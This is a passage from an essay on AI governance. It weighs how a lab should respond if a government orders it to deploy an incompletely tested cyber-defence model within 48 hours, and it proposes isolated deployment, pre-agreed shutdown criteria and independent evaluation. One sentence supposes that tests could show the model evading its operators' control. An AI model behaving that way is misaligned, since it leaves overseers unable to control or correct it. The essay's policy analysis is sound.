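Finally, suppose a government invokes emergency powers and orders a lab to deploy a new model for cyber defence within 48 hours. The lab has not finished testing whether the model will reliably follow its operators' instructions and whether it will help attackers. No government is publicly known to have given such an order, although Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes one easier to imagine.

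The government could have a strong case. If a foreign power is already attacking hospitals and power grids, delay also kills people. A lab can always run more tests, and elected officials have the authority to accept risks in an emergency. These officials may also know things about the attack that they cannot share with the lab.

But a deployment may be impossible to undo if the model damages the systems it is meant to protect, or if someone steals it. The best defence of the June export order was the risk of harm before a court could rule. Here, that risk is a reason to delay deployment until a judge has heard both sides.

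The lab should first negotiate the scope of the deployment. It could offer the model to a small group of government specialists on an isolated network, keep testing it, and agree with the government on which test results would make them switch it off. Officials would get help quickly, and both sides would learn more about the risk.

If officials insist on full deployment when tests are incomplete but early results are good, the lab can comply under protest and put its warnings in writing. It should refuse and ask a court for an emergency stay, even at the risk of heavy penalties, if the tests have already shown that the model evades its operators' control.

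Officials may not believe the lab's warning, especially if the lab has a commercial reason to delay. The lab will be more credible if, before the emergency, it agreed with an independent evaluator on which tests to run and which results would rule out deployment. It could then show officials that it had not invented its standard to resist their demand.
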